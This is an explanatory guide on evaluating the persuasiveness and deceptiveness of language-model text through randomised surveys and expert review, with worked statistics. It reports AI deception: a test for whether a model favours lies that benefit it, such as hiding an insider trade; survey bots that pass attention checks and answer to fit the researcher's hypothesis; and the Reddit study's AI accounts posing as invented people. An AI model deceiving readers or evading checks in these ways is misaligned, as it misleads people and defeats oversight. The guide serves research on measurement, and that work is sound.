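# Measuring how persuasive or deceptive generated text is: user surveys and expert review

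## What it means to measure persuasion and deception

People use language models, programs that generate text in response to a written request, to draft campaign messages, health advice, advertising and fiction. Some of that text changes what readers think, whether or not anyone intended it to. Researchers study this effect mainly by having ordinary people read a text and answer survey questions, or by asking trained reviewers to judge the text against written criteria.

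Suppose a language model writes a message supporting a town tax on sugary drinks. An evaluator could ask whether readers find the message convincing, whether they support the tax more after reading it, whether they go on to sign a petition for it, or whether they come away with a false belief, for instance that a similar tax halved childhood obesity in the next town. These are four separate questions, but people tend to blur them when they use the word "persuasive". A reader can find the message convincing without changing her opinion, or change her opinion without signing the petition. If accurate evidence in the message increases her support, the message has persuaded her without deceiving her.

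*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, reviews experiments made public between January 2022 and October 2025 and lists their outcomes separately: change in belief, change in attitude, behaviour (intended or actual) and perceived effectiveness. A belief is a view about what is true, and an attitude is a leaning for or against something. Perceived effectiveness, or rated convincingness, is the reader's own judgement of how persuasive a text is. Measured persuasion is the change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour that the text causes, which a researcher has to estimate against a comparison group.

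### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence that shapes a belief or an action and that a person could at least in theory resist, which excludes coercion. The paper distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives the reader relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the reader's ability to decide for herself. It treats deception as a kind of manipulation that instils a false belief.

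Real texts mix these. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach may cite good health research and shame the client's body in the same conversation. Philosophers also disagree about where manipulation begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of the competing accounts into those based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure, and each has trouble with some familiar case. Defining manipulation as hidden influence excludes nagging and guilt trips, because the target can see what is going on, and defining it as trickery excludes peer pressure. Philosophers still dispute whether a surgeon manipulates a patient by quoting a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, warns that people who use these words without agreed meanings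 risk arguing past each other. Two studies that each report a "rate of manipulation" may likewise have counted different things, so evaluators need to write down what counts as manipulation before anyone labels a text.

El-Sayed and colleagues also separate the process of persuasion (how a text works on the reader) from its outcome (what the reader then believes or does). A model might make an honest, well-argued case for a healthier diet to someone who then develops an eating disorder, so that a sound process has a harmful outcome. A message full of false urgency uses a manipulative process even if it leaves every reader unmoved. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), measures the process by counting manipulative cues and the outcome by comparing people's beliefs and behaviour. A shift in belief is not enough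 to tell whether good arguments or manipulative cues produced it, because both can contribute.

Deception has to be judged largely by whether anyone ends up with a false belief. If nobody does, there has been at most an attempt to deceive. Checking whether each sentence is true is not enough, because true statements can deceive. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) describes a politician who tells voters that "some people may have to pay higher taxes" while knowing that everyone will. A fact-checker could pass that sentence, but most listeners would wrongly conclude that not everyone will pay more.

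### Intent and effect

*The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say that Steffi misled Paul but did not deceive him. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) reports broad agreement that deception involves this sort of intention.

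Under the traditional definition, showing that a language model is deceptive requires evidence of a belief and an aim inside the model, and both are hard to establish. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), model beliefs are much less stable than those of people or animals. Changing the prompt can alter a model's beliefs or make it play a role, and experimenters struggle to tell which has happened. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) urges caution with the word "deception" unless researchers can show that the system had an accurate picture of the facts while it misled someone.

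Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates the difficulty with a machine that tosses two coins. One coin determines whether the machine trades on inside information, and the other whether it admits doing so. With fair coins, a quarter of runs end in a concealed illegal trade. An observer who saw only those runs would call the machine a liar, but nothing in it selects the false report for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov suggests testing whether a model favours a falsehood more when the falsehood benefits the model, for example whether it leans towards denying a profitable trade it made but not towards confessing to a trade it never made. This test requires the scores the model gives to its possible answers, which a survey of readers can't provide.

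Other researchers define deception by what it does. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) borrows a functional definition from the study of animal behaviour, on the grounds that researchers cannot yet say whether intention is a useful idea for models. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, call a signal deceptive when it leads the receiver to form a mistaken belief and act reasonably on it in a way that benefits the sender. Their definition does not require intention, but one of its formal conditions compares the receiver's belief with the sender's, so it still raises the question of what a model believes.

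Tarsney goes furthest and looks only at the reader. Let *p* be the probability she gives to a claim before reading, *p′* the probability she gives it afterwards, and *q* the probability she would endorse if she had seen all the relevant information available and had enough time to think. For a yes-or-no question, the text is deceptive if it tends to increase her distance from *q*:

|*p′* − *q*| > |*p* − *q*|

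Suppose she starts at 60% and would settle at 70%. A text that lowers her to 50% is deceptive because it doubles her distance from 70%, from 10 points to 20. A text that raises her to 75% is not deceptive, since it leaves her only 5 points away. Raising her to 95% would be deceptive even though it moves her in the right direction, because she ends up 25 points away. An evaluator can estimate all three quantities, at least roughly, by asking people questions, without a theory of machine minds. But Tarsney expects this to take thousands of hours of human work for a single model.

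Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that behavioural definitions group simple, fairly harmless cases with strategic ones and give little guidance on what to look for inside a model. The objection is fair if the aim is to predict what a system will do next. Tarsney grants that a system that intends to deceive might do so in a wider range of circumstances than one that doesn't. But the objection doesn't affect the measurement of readers' beliefs. People who wrongly think the drinks tax halved obesity are equally wrong whether the model deceived them strategically, repeated an error from its training data or followed a campaigner's orders. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) suggests that unintended manipulation by AI may turn out to be a greater threat than deliberate manipulation.

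The EU's AI Act also gives weight to effects. Article 5 bans certain manipulative and deceptive techniques that have the "objective" or the "effect" of materially distorting behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets this wording as covering cases without any intention to manipulate. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, has nearly the same phrase. The ban has other conditions, including actual or likely significant harm, so a measured shift in belief alone would not trigger it.

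An evaluator can therefore measure a text's deceptive effect, meaning how much it increases readers' belief in a false claim, whatever the intent behind it. This measure is simpler than Tarsney's because it compares readers' beliefs with the facts rather than with their own considered view. Someone has to establish the facts, so it works best on claims that good evidence can settle.

### A small experiment

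The word "causes" matters in these definitions. If an evaluator surveyed people who had already read the drinks-tax message, their support might look high because supporters had sought the message out. Random assignment avoids this problem. The evaluator recruits 400 people, and a computer randomly picks 200 to read the message. The other 200 read something of similar length about an unrelated subject, which is the control condition. Because the groups are chosen at random, they should be alike on average in politics, age and everything else.

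Afterwards everyone rates their support for the tax from 0 to 100. Suppose the message group averages 56 and the control group 50. The treatment effect is the difference:

56 − 50 = 6 percentage points

Here a percentage point is one unit on the 0–100 scale. The figure is an average, so it would be the same whether every reader moved by 6 points or one reader in ten moved by 60 and the rest not at all.

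To judge whether 6 points could be luck, the evaluator needs to know how much people differ from one another. The standard deviation measures this: it is the typical distance of individual answers from their average (strictly, the square root of the average squared distance). If half a group answered 25 and the other half 75, the average would be 50 and the standard deviation 25. Suppose it is 25 in both groups. The uncertainty in the difference between them, known as the standard error, is then

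√(25²/200 + 25²/200) = 2.5 points

A 95% confidence interval runs about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 1.1 to 10.9. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so the message probably did raise support, but the rise could be trivial or large. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many people. With only 50 people in each group, the interval would run from −3.8 to 15.8, which includes zero, so the evaluator could not rule out that the message had no effect.

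Researchers often also divide the effect by the standard deviation, which gives 6/25 = 0.24 here, to compare studies that used different scales. An interval accounts only for random variation, so it doesn't correct for a badly worded question or an unsuitable control condition.

### Stories, policy messages and factual claims

The right outcome to measure depends on the kind of text. Suppose the model writes a short story about a shopkeeper whom the drinks tax drives out of business. Researchers can ask readers how many real shops they think such taxes have closed and whether they support the tax, then compare their answers with those of people who read a different story. It makes little sense to ask whether readers believe the story, because they know that the shopkeeper does not exist. If asked whether the story is "convincing", some readers will take the word to mean lifelike.

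For a policy message, the natural outcome to measure is support for the policy. A six-point shift is realistic, since Noels and colleagues cite a large experiment in which a single message from a language model moved policy attitudes by about that much. Support has no correct value, so a rise in it cannot show deception. To test for deception, the evaluator has to add questions about the factual premises, such as what happened to obesity in the next town.

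A factual claim has a right answer, and an evaluator can ask readers how likely they think the claim is to be true. The result can still depend on which claim the evaluator chooses. One of Tarsney's examples is a system that conceals evidence about vaccine side effects in order to strengthen the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. Its readers may end up closer to the truth about general safety but further from it about side effects. The same text can be deceptive on one question and harmless on another, so a finding of deception means little unless the evaluator names the claim.

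### What readers and experts can observe

A user survey can record how readers rate a text, what they say they believe and, if it offers them a real choice, what they do. With random assignment, it can also show what the text changed. It is a poor way to find out how the text worked, because readers will not report a figure as false if they have accepted it, and they cannot report influence they did not notice.

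Expert reviewers have roughly the opposite strengths. An epidemiologist can check the obesity figure and spot the study the message left out. A specialist in persuasion can mark manipulative cues, which are features that pressure readers without giving them reasons, such as false urgency or an appeal to guilt. Neither can see how the text affects people without their training. An expert who says a message "would fool most people" is making a forecast that a survey could test. Showing a deceptive effect requires experts to establish that the claim is false and a randomised survey to establish that the text led more people to believe it.

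| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Readers find the text convincing | Ratings from people like its intended readers | The evaluator's own impression |
| The text changes opinions | Random assignment, a control condition, and a treatment effect on beliefs or attitudes with its confidence interval | High ratings of convincingness |
| The text changes behaviour | The same design, with a recorded act such as a signature or a donation | A change of opinion, or a stated intention to act |
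| The text has a deceptive effect | The same design, with questions about a specific claim that good evidence shows to be false | A list of false statements in the text |
| The text works by manipulation | Expert review against written criteria for manipulative cues | A large change in opinion |
| The text harms its readers | A treatment effect, plus evidence that the new belief or action damages their interests | The presence of manipulative cues, if the claim is about outcomes |
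| The model aimed to deceive | Evidence about the model's workings, such as whether it favours a falsehood more when misleading someone pays | A deceptive effect on readers, however large |

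## Preparing the texts and recruiting the readers

The drinks-tax experiment tested a single message, so its estimate of 6 points applies only to that message. Evaluators usually want to know about the model that wrote it. A model given the same request twice will usually write two different messages, and one may work better than the other. If an evaluator generates a dozen drafts and tests her favourite, the result depends on her taste as well as the model.

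### Why one message cannot stand for a model

The large experiment behind the six-point figure for policy messages is a good example of how to avoid this. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, asked 24 language models to argue for 10 positions on US policy, such as abolishing the electoral college or tightening border restrictions. Each model wrote three messages per position, from three slightly different prompts, for a total of 720 messages. In April and May 2024 the researchers recruited 25,982 US adults and randomly assigned each one a position. Three quarters read an AI message, 5% read a message by a human author and 20% read nothing. Everyone then rated their support for the position from 0 to 100.

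The design is still useful, though the models are long out of date. Hackenburg and colleagues found that effects varied much more between messages than between models. After they adjusted for model size and issue, the standard deviation of the effects was 3.42 points across messages and 0.98 across models. If two equally persuasive models contribute one message each, the two effects will typically differ by √2 × 3.42 = 4.8 points because of chance differences in drafting, however many people read the messages.

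Texts are therefore a sample, just as readers are. Let τ be the standard deviation of effects between messages, *M* the number of messages, σ the standard deviation of readers' answers and *n* the number of people in each group. If the readers are spread evenly over the messages, the standard error of the model's average effect on one topic is roughly

√(τ²/*M* + 2σ²/*n*)

With τ = 3.42 and σ = 25, a measured effect of 6 points has these intervals:

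| Messages | People per group | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4.2 | −2.3 to 14.3 |
| 10 | 200 | 2.7 | 0.7 to 11.3 |
| 40 | 200 | 2.6 | 1.0 to 11.0 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 3.4 | −0.7 to 12.7 |
| 40 | 10,000 | 0.6 | 4.7 to 7.3 |

Even ten thousand readers per group can't make up for testing only one message. Going from one message to ten requires almost no extra resources and helps a great deal, while going from ten to forty helps little unless the evaluator also recruits more readers. The number of readers depends on a separate calculation, based on the smallest effect worth detecting. The value of τ here comes from political messages, some of them written by very weak models, so an evaluator with a different kind of text should estimate it from her own data, which requires more than one message.

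Spreading readers over many texts leaves few for each one. The assignment probabilities in the 720-message experiment imply about 80 readers for each message from the two commercial models and about a dozen for each one from the 14 smallest models. A dozen readers reveal almost nothing about one message, but a small model's 30 messages together had about 350 readers. Hackenburg and colleagues combined the results with a random-effects meta-analysis, which treats the tested messages as a sample from a larger set and estimates their average effect and how much the effect varies between messages.

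Studies also need to sample topics, because a model that argues well for a drinks tax may do worse on immigration. The average effect had a standard deviation of 2.32 points across the ten issues. It was fairly small for affirmative action and much larger for veterans' healthcare.

### Fixing the selection rule, length and label

Some drafts are off topic, argue the wrong side or are gibberish. Hackenburg and colleagues kept such messages in the experiment and scored every message from 0 to 3, giving one point each for legible English, the right topic and the right side. They estimated that models averaging 2 or less did not persuade at all. Larger models persuaded more, but this advantage was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the score. If they had removed the failed messages beforehand, they would probably have found smaller differences between models.

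An evaluator can reasonably keep every draft, to measure what a model produces on request, or drop the failures, to measure what a user gets after reading the drafts before sending them. A determined campaigner might send only the best of 16. If effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.42 points and the campaigner could pick the best draft without error, it would beat the model's average by about 1.77 standard deviations, or 6 points, which would double the drinks-tax effect. Nobody picks that well, so the real gain would be smaller, but it could still be much larger than a difference between models. The evaluator has to choose the rule before seeing any results, apply it to every model and report how many drafts it removed.

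Evaluators need a rule for message length because longer messages can include more facts. The 2024 prompts specified about 200 words, and readers saw messages of roughly 150 to 250. A practical rule is to state the length in the prompt, accept a fixed range and replace any draft outside it with the next one from the same prompt, since trimming drafts by hand would mix the evaluator's writing with the model's.

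Every model should also argue for the same positions. Hackenburg and colleagues took theirs from an earlier study, which had shown that people's views on these issues could change and were not already near one end of the scale. Choosing such issues makes differences between models easier to detect, but it means the average effect is measured on issues where people can be persuaded.

The evaluator must also decide whether to tell readers that a machine wrote the text, since an AI label can make a message less persuasive. Noels and colleagues describe experiments that hid the author, and others that randomly assigned different labels to identical texts to measure the label's effect. It makes sense to hide the author when studying covert influence and to show a label when testing a product that will carry one. In the 720-message experiment, the researchers recorded readers' support before asking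 who they thought had written the message, so the question could not make them suspicious beforehand.

### Who the readers are

Most of these experiments recruit through crowd platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where people sign up to take paid surveys. A probability-based panel instead invites people drawn at random from the population. The difference matters a great deal for a poll. In slides for the American Association for Public Opinion Research conference, Langer (2026) quotes the association's advice that researchers using volunteer panels should avoid claims of "representativeness".

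An unrepresentative sample matters less for a treatment effect, because random assignment makes the two groups alike whoever takes part. But the effect can differ between kinds of people. Suppose the drinks-tax message moves Democrats by 8 points and Republicans by 4. A sample that is 70% Democrats will show an effect of 6.8 points, and an evenly split one 6.0. Hackenburg and colleagues' sample leaned liberal, Democratic and female. They argue that this would at worst inflate all the effects alike, leaving the comparison between models intact, and cite other work in which volunteer samples gave similar effects to nationally representative ones. Their defence is reasonable for ranking models but weaker for the claim that a message moves "the public" by 6 points.

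*Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* compares sources of volunteer respondents, with 13,053 people in total. It finds that samples with quotas for characteristics such as age and sex were more representative of the population, but their respondents were often less attentive or honest. Two attention checks early in the survey improved the answers without making the sample less representative.

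Some respondents click through surveys for the money. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* surveyed 11,114 people and included four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a made-up social network. In all, 18% failed at least one of the four questions. Removing these respondents cut the share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 other yes-or-no questions from 7% to 1%. Keeping only respondents who could be matched to voter records discarded 64% of the sample, including many honest people who did not want to give their address, and left the remaining data worse.

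Respondents who don't read the text usually shrink the measured effect. If *c* is the share of such respondents and *e* is the difference they show between the two groups, then

measured effect = (1 − *c*) × true effect + *c* × *e*

With *c* = 18% and *e* = 0, a true effect of 6 points comes out as 4.9.

Attention checks belong before random assignment. If the evaluator removes people after they have read the text, the text may influence who fails, and the groups are no longer alike. Dropouts cause the same problem. In the 720-message experiment, 188 people, well under 1%, left after passing the check. The rate was highest, at 2.2%, among people who read the smallest model's messages, probably because those messages were so bad. Only eight of these readers dropped out, so the bias was negligible.

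The evaluator must also limit how many texts each person reads, and Hackenburg and colleagues allowed only one. Having each person read several saves money and lets the evaluator compare the same person's responses to different texts, but earlier texts can affect reactions to later ones, and readers get tired or work out what the study is about. One text per topic is the safe choice for measuring a change of opinion. Someone who only rates texts can read a few more, if a computer shuffles the order and the analysis allows for several answers from the same person.

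### When language models answer the survey

Attention checks were designed to catch careless people and crude bots. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that uses a language model to fill in surveys, and it passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. The program gives each simulated respondent an age, income and education, keeps track of earlier answers and types with plausible mistakes. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the program typed 17 every time. Westwood also showed that the program could infer what a researcher hoped to find and answer accordingly. This is a particular danger for persuasion experiments, because any competent model can identify which position a message supports.

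Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey from a link is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that tracks identities, devices and behaviour over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody else can test the program. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Still, they draw a useful distinction between a program that answers without any human and a person who pastes a question into a chatbot.

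Estimates conflict on how common fully automated answering is. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* and flagged 11–16% on MTurk but 1% or fewer on every other platform. The flagged answers looked more like the work of scripted bots than of language models. Differences between platforms in the quality of human respondents had an effect several times larger. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that Prolific paid for the study and employs two of its authors. In a trial, Prolific's detector caught all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood points out that outsiders cannot check this because Prolific has not released the detector.

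*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher figures, with 6% to 41% of participants failing AI-detection tests on seven platforms, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. That gap may overstate the number of AI agents, since someone distracted at home may fail a test they would pass in front of a researcher. Both studies found little sign of AI agents on some platforms, so the choice of platform matters more than any average.

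People who get help from a chatbot are harder to count. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports small surveys with 250 people in total, which found signs of AI help in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, from 408 Prolific workers who agreed to have their ChatGPT histories matched to their Prolific records. Two thirds had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services that the researchers could not see, or lower, because all of them were weekly ChatGPT users.

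If 10% of answers come from machines that ignore the message, the formula for inattentive readers gives 5.4 points for a true effect of 6. If the machines instead guess the hypothesis and their answers show 40 points more support in the message group, the estimate rises to 9.4. At 1%, the two estimates are 5.9 and 6.3, so the error hardly matters. An evaluator on a well-run platform can accept the present rate of machine answers, but she should check it in her own data.

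It is getting harder to check whether survey answers come from people. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that software for spotting AI-written text easily caught simple copying but did little better than chance against programs that posed as a complete person. Those programs still left traces in their behaviour across the survey. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, and found that measures such as disabling copy and paste reduced AI use without always improving the data. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, suggest recruiting widely for a first study and inviting back only those who gave good answers. This fits the finding that a few workers produce most of the bad data, although careful respondents may not react to a text as others do. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated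 Contamination in Online Research*, recommends that researchers report how much their results would change under different assumed rates of AI answering.

Some researchers use simulated respondents on purpose, because they are fast and cheap. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, report that simulated respondents estimated US public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same Pew report, adds that they exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look almost universal. In a persuasion study described by Noels and colleagues, simulated users predicted that personalised chatbots would greatly increase environmentally friendly behaviour, but real people showed no significant change. Simulated readers may help an evaluator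 find confusing questions before the survey starts, but measuring the treatment effect requires real readers.

### Consent, debriefing and exposure to harm

Telling readers "this message was written by a machine to change your mind" would alter the reaction the study is meant to measure. Researchers can withhold this information and still obtain consent honestly. The consent form can state that the text may be one-sided or inaccurate, that the researchers will explain its origin and purpose at the end, and that participants may stop at any time without losing payment. Participants then agree to some concealment without knowing exactly what is concealed.

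The debriefing is the explanation participants receive at the end of the survey. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained consent from everyone and debriefed them after the last question. If the text contained falsehoods, the debriefing should name each false claim and give the correct facts with a source, because a general warning is not enough. If the survey asked about a false claim, the control group needs the correction too, since they may have first heard the claim in the question. Asking about the claim again after the debriefing shows whether the correction worked. People who quit halfway miss the debriefing, so the researcher should send it to them through the platform.

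Recruiting more readers also means misleading more people. If a text raises the share of people who believe a false claim by 6 percentage points, about 12 more people will believe it in a sample of 200, and about 600 more in a sample of 10,000. The debriefing has to reach all of them. Evaluators should therefore use falsehoods that readers are unlikely to act on before the debriefing, such as a wrong figure about a tax in another town. They should leave false medical advice to expert reviewers, who can judge it without exposing the public to it. Someone also needs to read every generated text before participants do, since a model may add claims that nobody requested.

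### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, who did not know they were in a study. Users of the forum, which has almost 4 million members, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta" (∆).

The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes assigning each new post at random to one of three kinds of AI reply. For a generic reply, the models received only the post. For a personalised reply, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each reply, the software produced 16 drafts,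 a language model chose one through a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted it, usually within the hour.

Personalised replies received a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and the third kind 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. The first two figures are too close to suggest that personal information helped. The experiment randomly assigned each post a type of reply, which supports comparing the AI replies with each other, but not the more striking comparison with people. Human commenters chose which posts to answer, and their comments weren't picked by tournament from 16 drafts, as the AI replies were. The experiment also had no control group of posts without an AI reply, so it can't show how many posters would have changed their minds anyway.

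Missing data could also have inflated the rate. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped those later deleted, which left 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, those 478 comments earned roughly 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts would have produced one, the rate would be about 7%, still above the human figure. A delta records what someone did in a real setting, which most surveys don't, but it is a yes-or-no signal that doesn't show how far a view moved or whether the change lasted.

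The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university. They objected that nobody had agreed to take part, that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments and that the researchers had profiled its users. Some accounts had also used false identities, including that of a sexual assault survivor. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the study, saying that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless, and that the public needed to know how persuasive AI systems are. They later decided not to publish the full results.

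The reply is strongest on realism. People in a paid survey know that someone is watching them, and users of this forum had at least asked for counterarguments, though from other people. But a comment from an invented survivor deceives its reader even if its wording is harmless. The university's ethics committee had approved the experiment, and the researchers planned to disclose it afterwards, but by then nobody could refuse to take part, and the disclosure couldn't reach every passing reader of a public thread. The researchers could have given users a choice by recruiting those who agreed in advance that some replies over the following month might come from a machine. These volunteers would have been more suspicious than ordinary users, so the estimate would have been less realistic.

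### A preregistration

A preregistration is a public, dated plan that researchers file before they collect data. It stops them from quietly changing the outcome, the exclusions or the choice of texts once they know which version gives the best result. Researchers can still run unplanned analyses, but readers can tell which ones were unplanned. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, state that they had not preregistered their analysis of failed drafts. Preregistration does not make a study ethical, and the Reddit researchers had filed a plan too.

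For a larger version of the drinks-tax experiment, the plan could be as short as this:

1. The study will estimate how much messages from one named version of a model raise support for a town tax on sugary drinks.
2. The model will write 40 messages, ten from each of four attached prompts, at its default settings. The evaluators will replace a draft only if it is a refusal or falls outside 150–250 words, will use the next draft from the same prompt, and will report the number replaced.
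3. Two reviewers will check the messages for false statements before anyone else reads them. They will withdraw any message that could lead a reader to harm herself, and the evaluators will report each withdrawal.
4. The evaluators will recruit adults through Prolific until 800 have passed two attention checks and typed, without pasting, an answer to one open question. All three tests come before random assignment.
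5. A computer will assign 400 people to read one message each, with no author named, and 400 to read a text of similar length about an unrelated subject.
6. The main outcome is the average of four questions about support for the tax, each on a 0–100 scale, which everyone answers straight after reading.
7. The analysis will compare the two group averages, adjust for political party as recorded before reading, and give a 95% interval that treats both messages and readers as samples. It will include everyone who answers the four questions and report dropouts by group.
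8. The consent form will warn that the text may be one-sided or inaccurate. The debriefing will reveal that a model wrote the messages and correct every false statement that the reviewers found, and people who leave early will receive it through Prolific.

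## Measuring how far a text changes opinions

In the planned drinks-tax study, the evaluator asks each person about the tax once, after they read the text. Many persuasion researchers also ask the same question beforehand. The extra question takes each person a few seconds and can save the evaluator from recruiting hundreds more people.

The survey then runs as before, with an extra round of questions at the start. Everyone rates their support for the tax, and a computer assigns each person to the message or the control condition. Each group reads its text or, in a study of conversation, chats with a model. Everyone then answers the original questions again, and the researcher compares the two groups' second ratings, adjusting for the first.

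### The estimating equation

Let *X* be a person's first rating and *Y* the second, and let *T* be 1 for someone in the message group and 0 for someone in the control group. The researcher fits the equation

*Y* = *a* + *bT* + *cX* + *e*

by least squares, which means choosing *a*, *b* and *c* to make the squared errors *e* add up to as little as possible. The treatment effect is *b*. The number *c* shows how closely second ratings follow first ratings.

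Suppose the message group starts at 51 and ends at 58, while the control group starts at 50 and ends at 51.5. The second ratings differ by 6.5 points, but the message group happened to start one point higher. If *c* is 0.8, that head start accounts for 0.8 points of the difference:

*b* = (58 − 51.5) − 0.8 × (51 − 50) = 5.7 percentage points

A simpler method subtracts one group's change from the other's, which gives 7 − 1.5 = 5.5. With random assignment this estimate is also fair, but less precise. Let ρ be the correlation between first and second ratings, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each predicts the other perfectly. If both sets of ratings are equally spread out, the equation leaves 1 − ρ² of the variance in second ratings unexplained, and working with changes leaves 2(1 − ρ). These are 36% and 40% at a correlation of 0.8, and 84% and 120% at 0.4, where subtracting would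 be worse than ignoring the first ratings. *Balancing bias and variance in the design of behavioral studies* (2016) gives the standard advice to measure everyone beforehand and control for the result in the regression.

The first drinks-tax experiment, with 200 people per group, gave an interval from 1.1 to 10.9 points. If each person also rates their opinion before reading, and the analysis adjusts for that first rating, a correlation of 0.8 between the first and final ratings reduces the standard error from 2.5 to 1.5 points and narrows the interval to between 3.1 and 8.9.

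### Why before-and-after change is not enough

In the example, the message group rose by 7 points, but the control group also rose by 1.5 points, although it read nothing about the tax. Perhaps answering the first question made people think more about the tax, or some of them saw a news story. A researcher without a control group would report the full 7 points as the message's effect.

The mistake can be much larger when researchers select people by their first answer. Suppose the average rating is 50, and a researcher recruits only opponents of the tax, who average 20. Some of them oppose it that strongly, but others were in a bad mood or moved the slider carelessly. If the correlation between first and second ratings is 0.8 and nobody reads anything, the group's expected second rating is 50 − 0.8 × 30 = 26. That 6-point rise is as large as the effect of the drinks-tax message. Statisticians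 call this regression to the mean. A control group of opponents would rise by the same amount, so comparing the two groups removes this rise from the estimate.

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, asked 200 people five yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax fatty foods. Participants then either read paragraphs by a person or a bot, or discussed the questions with a person or a bot on Telegram, and answered again. In each of the four conditions, between 18% and 24% of answers changed, which the paper presents as strong evidence of persuasion. But the study had no control group that answered twice without reading or discussing anything. Because the share of changed answers counts switches in both directions, it would be above zero even if people were only answering inconsistently.

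In the same data, people often changed their answers when their partner had disagreed with them and mostly kept them when the partner had agreed. This is better evidence of persuasion, because random switching should not depend on what the partner thinks. The pattern was less consistent for people who read a bot's paragraphs. Havin and Kleinman also conclude, citing Bayesian tests, that bots were about as persuasive as people, and reading about as persuasive as talking. With 50 people per condition, though, the margin of error on a difference between two conditions is at least 7 percentage points either way.

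### How many people the survey needs

Before recruiting, the evaluator has to choose the smallest effect she would be sorry to miss, δ. She also has to limit two kinds of error. A 5% significance test means that a text with no effect will appear to have one in only one study out of twenty. Power of 80% means that a study will detect a true effect of size δ four times out of five. If σ is the standard deviation of the ratings, the number of people needed in each group is about

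*n* = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 − ρ²)/δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Without a first rating, ρ is zero.

Suppose she wants to detect an average shift of 4.6 points. This is slightly less than the 4.9 points she would expect if a message moved its readers by six points but 18% of respondents ignored it. With a standard deviation of 25 and no first rating, she needs 2 × 625 × 7.84/4.6² = 463 people per group. If she collects a first rating that has a correlation of 0.8 with the final one, she needs only 0.36 times as many, or 167 per group.

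| Effect to detect | No first rating | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pp | 272 | 204 | 98 |
| 4.6 pp | 463 | 347 | 167 |
| 3 pp | 1,089 | 817 | 392 |
| 1 pp | 9,800 | 7,350 | 3,528 |

By this standard, the first drinks-tax experiment was too small. With 200 people per group and no first rating, it had about a 67% chance of detecting a true effect of 6 points.

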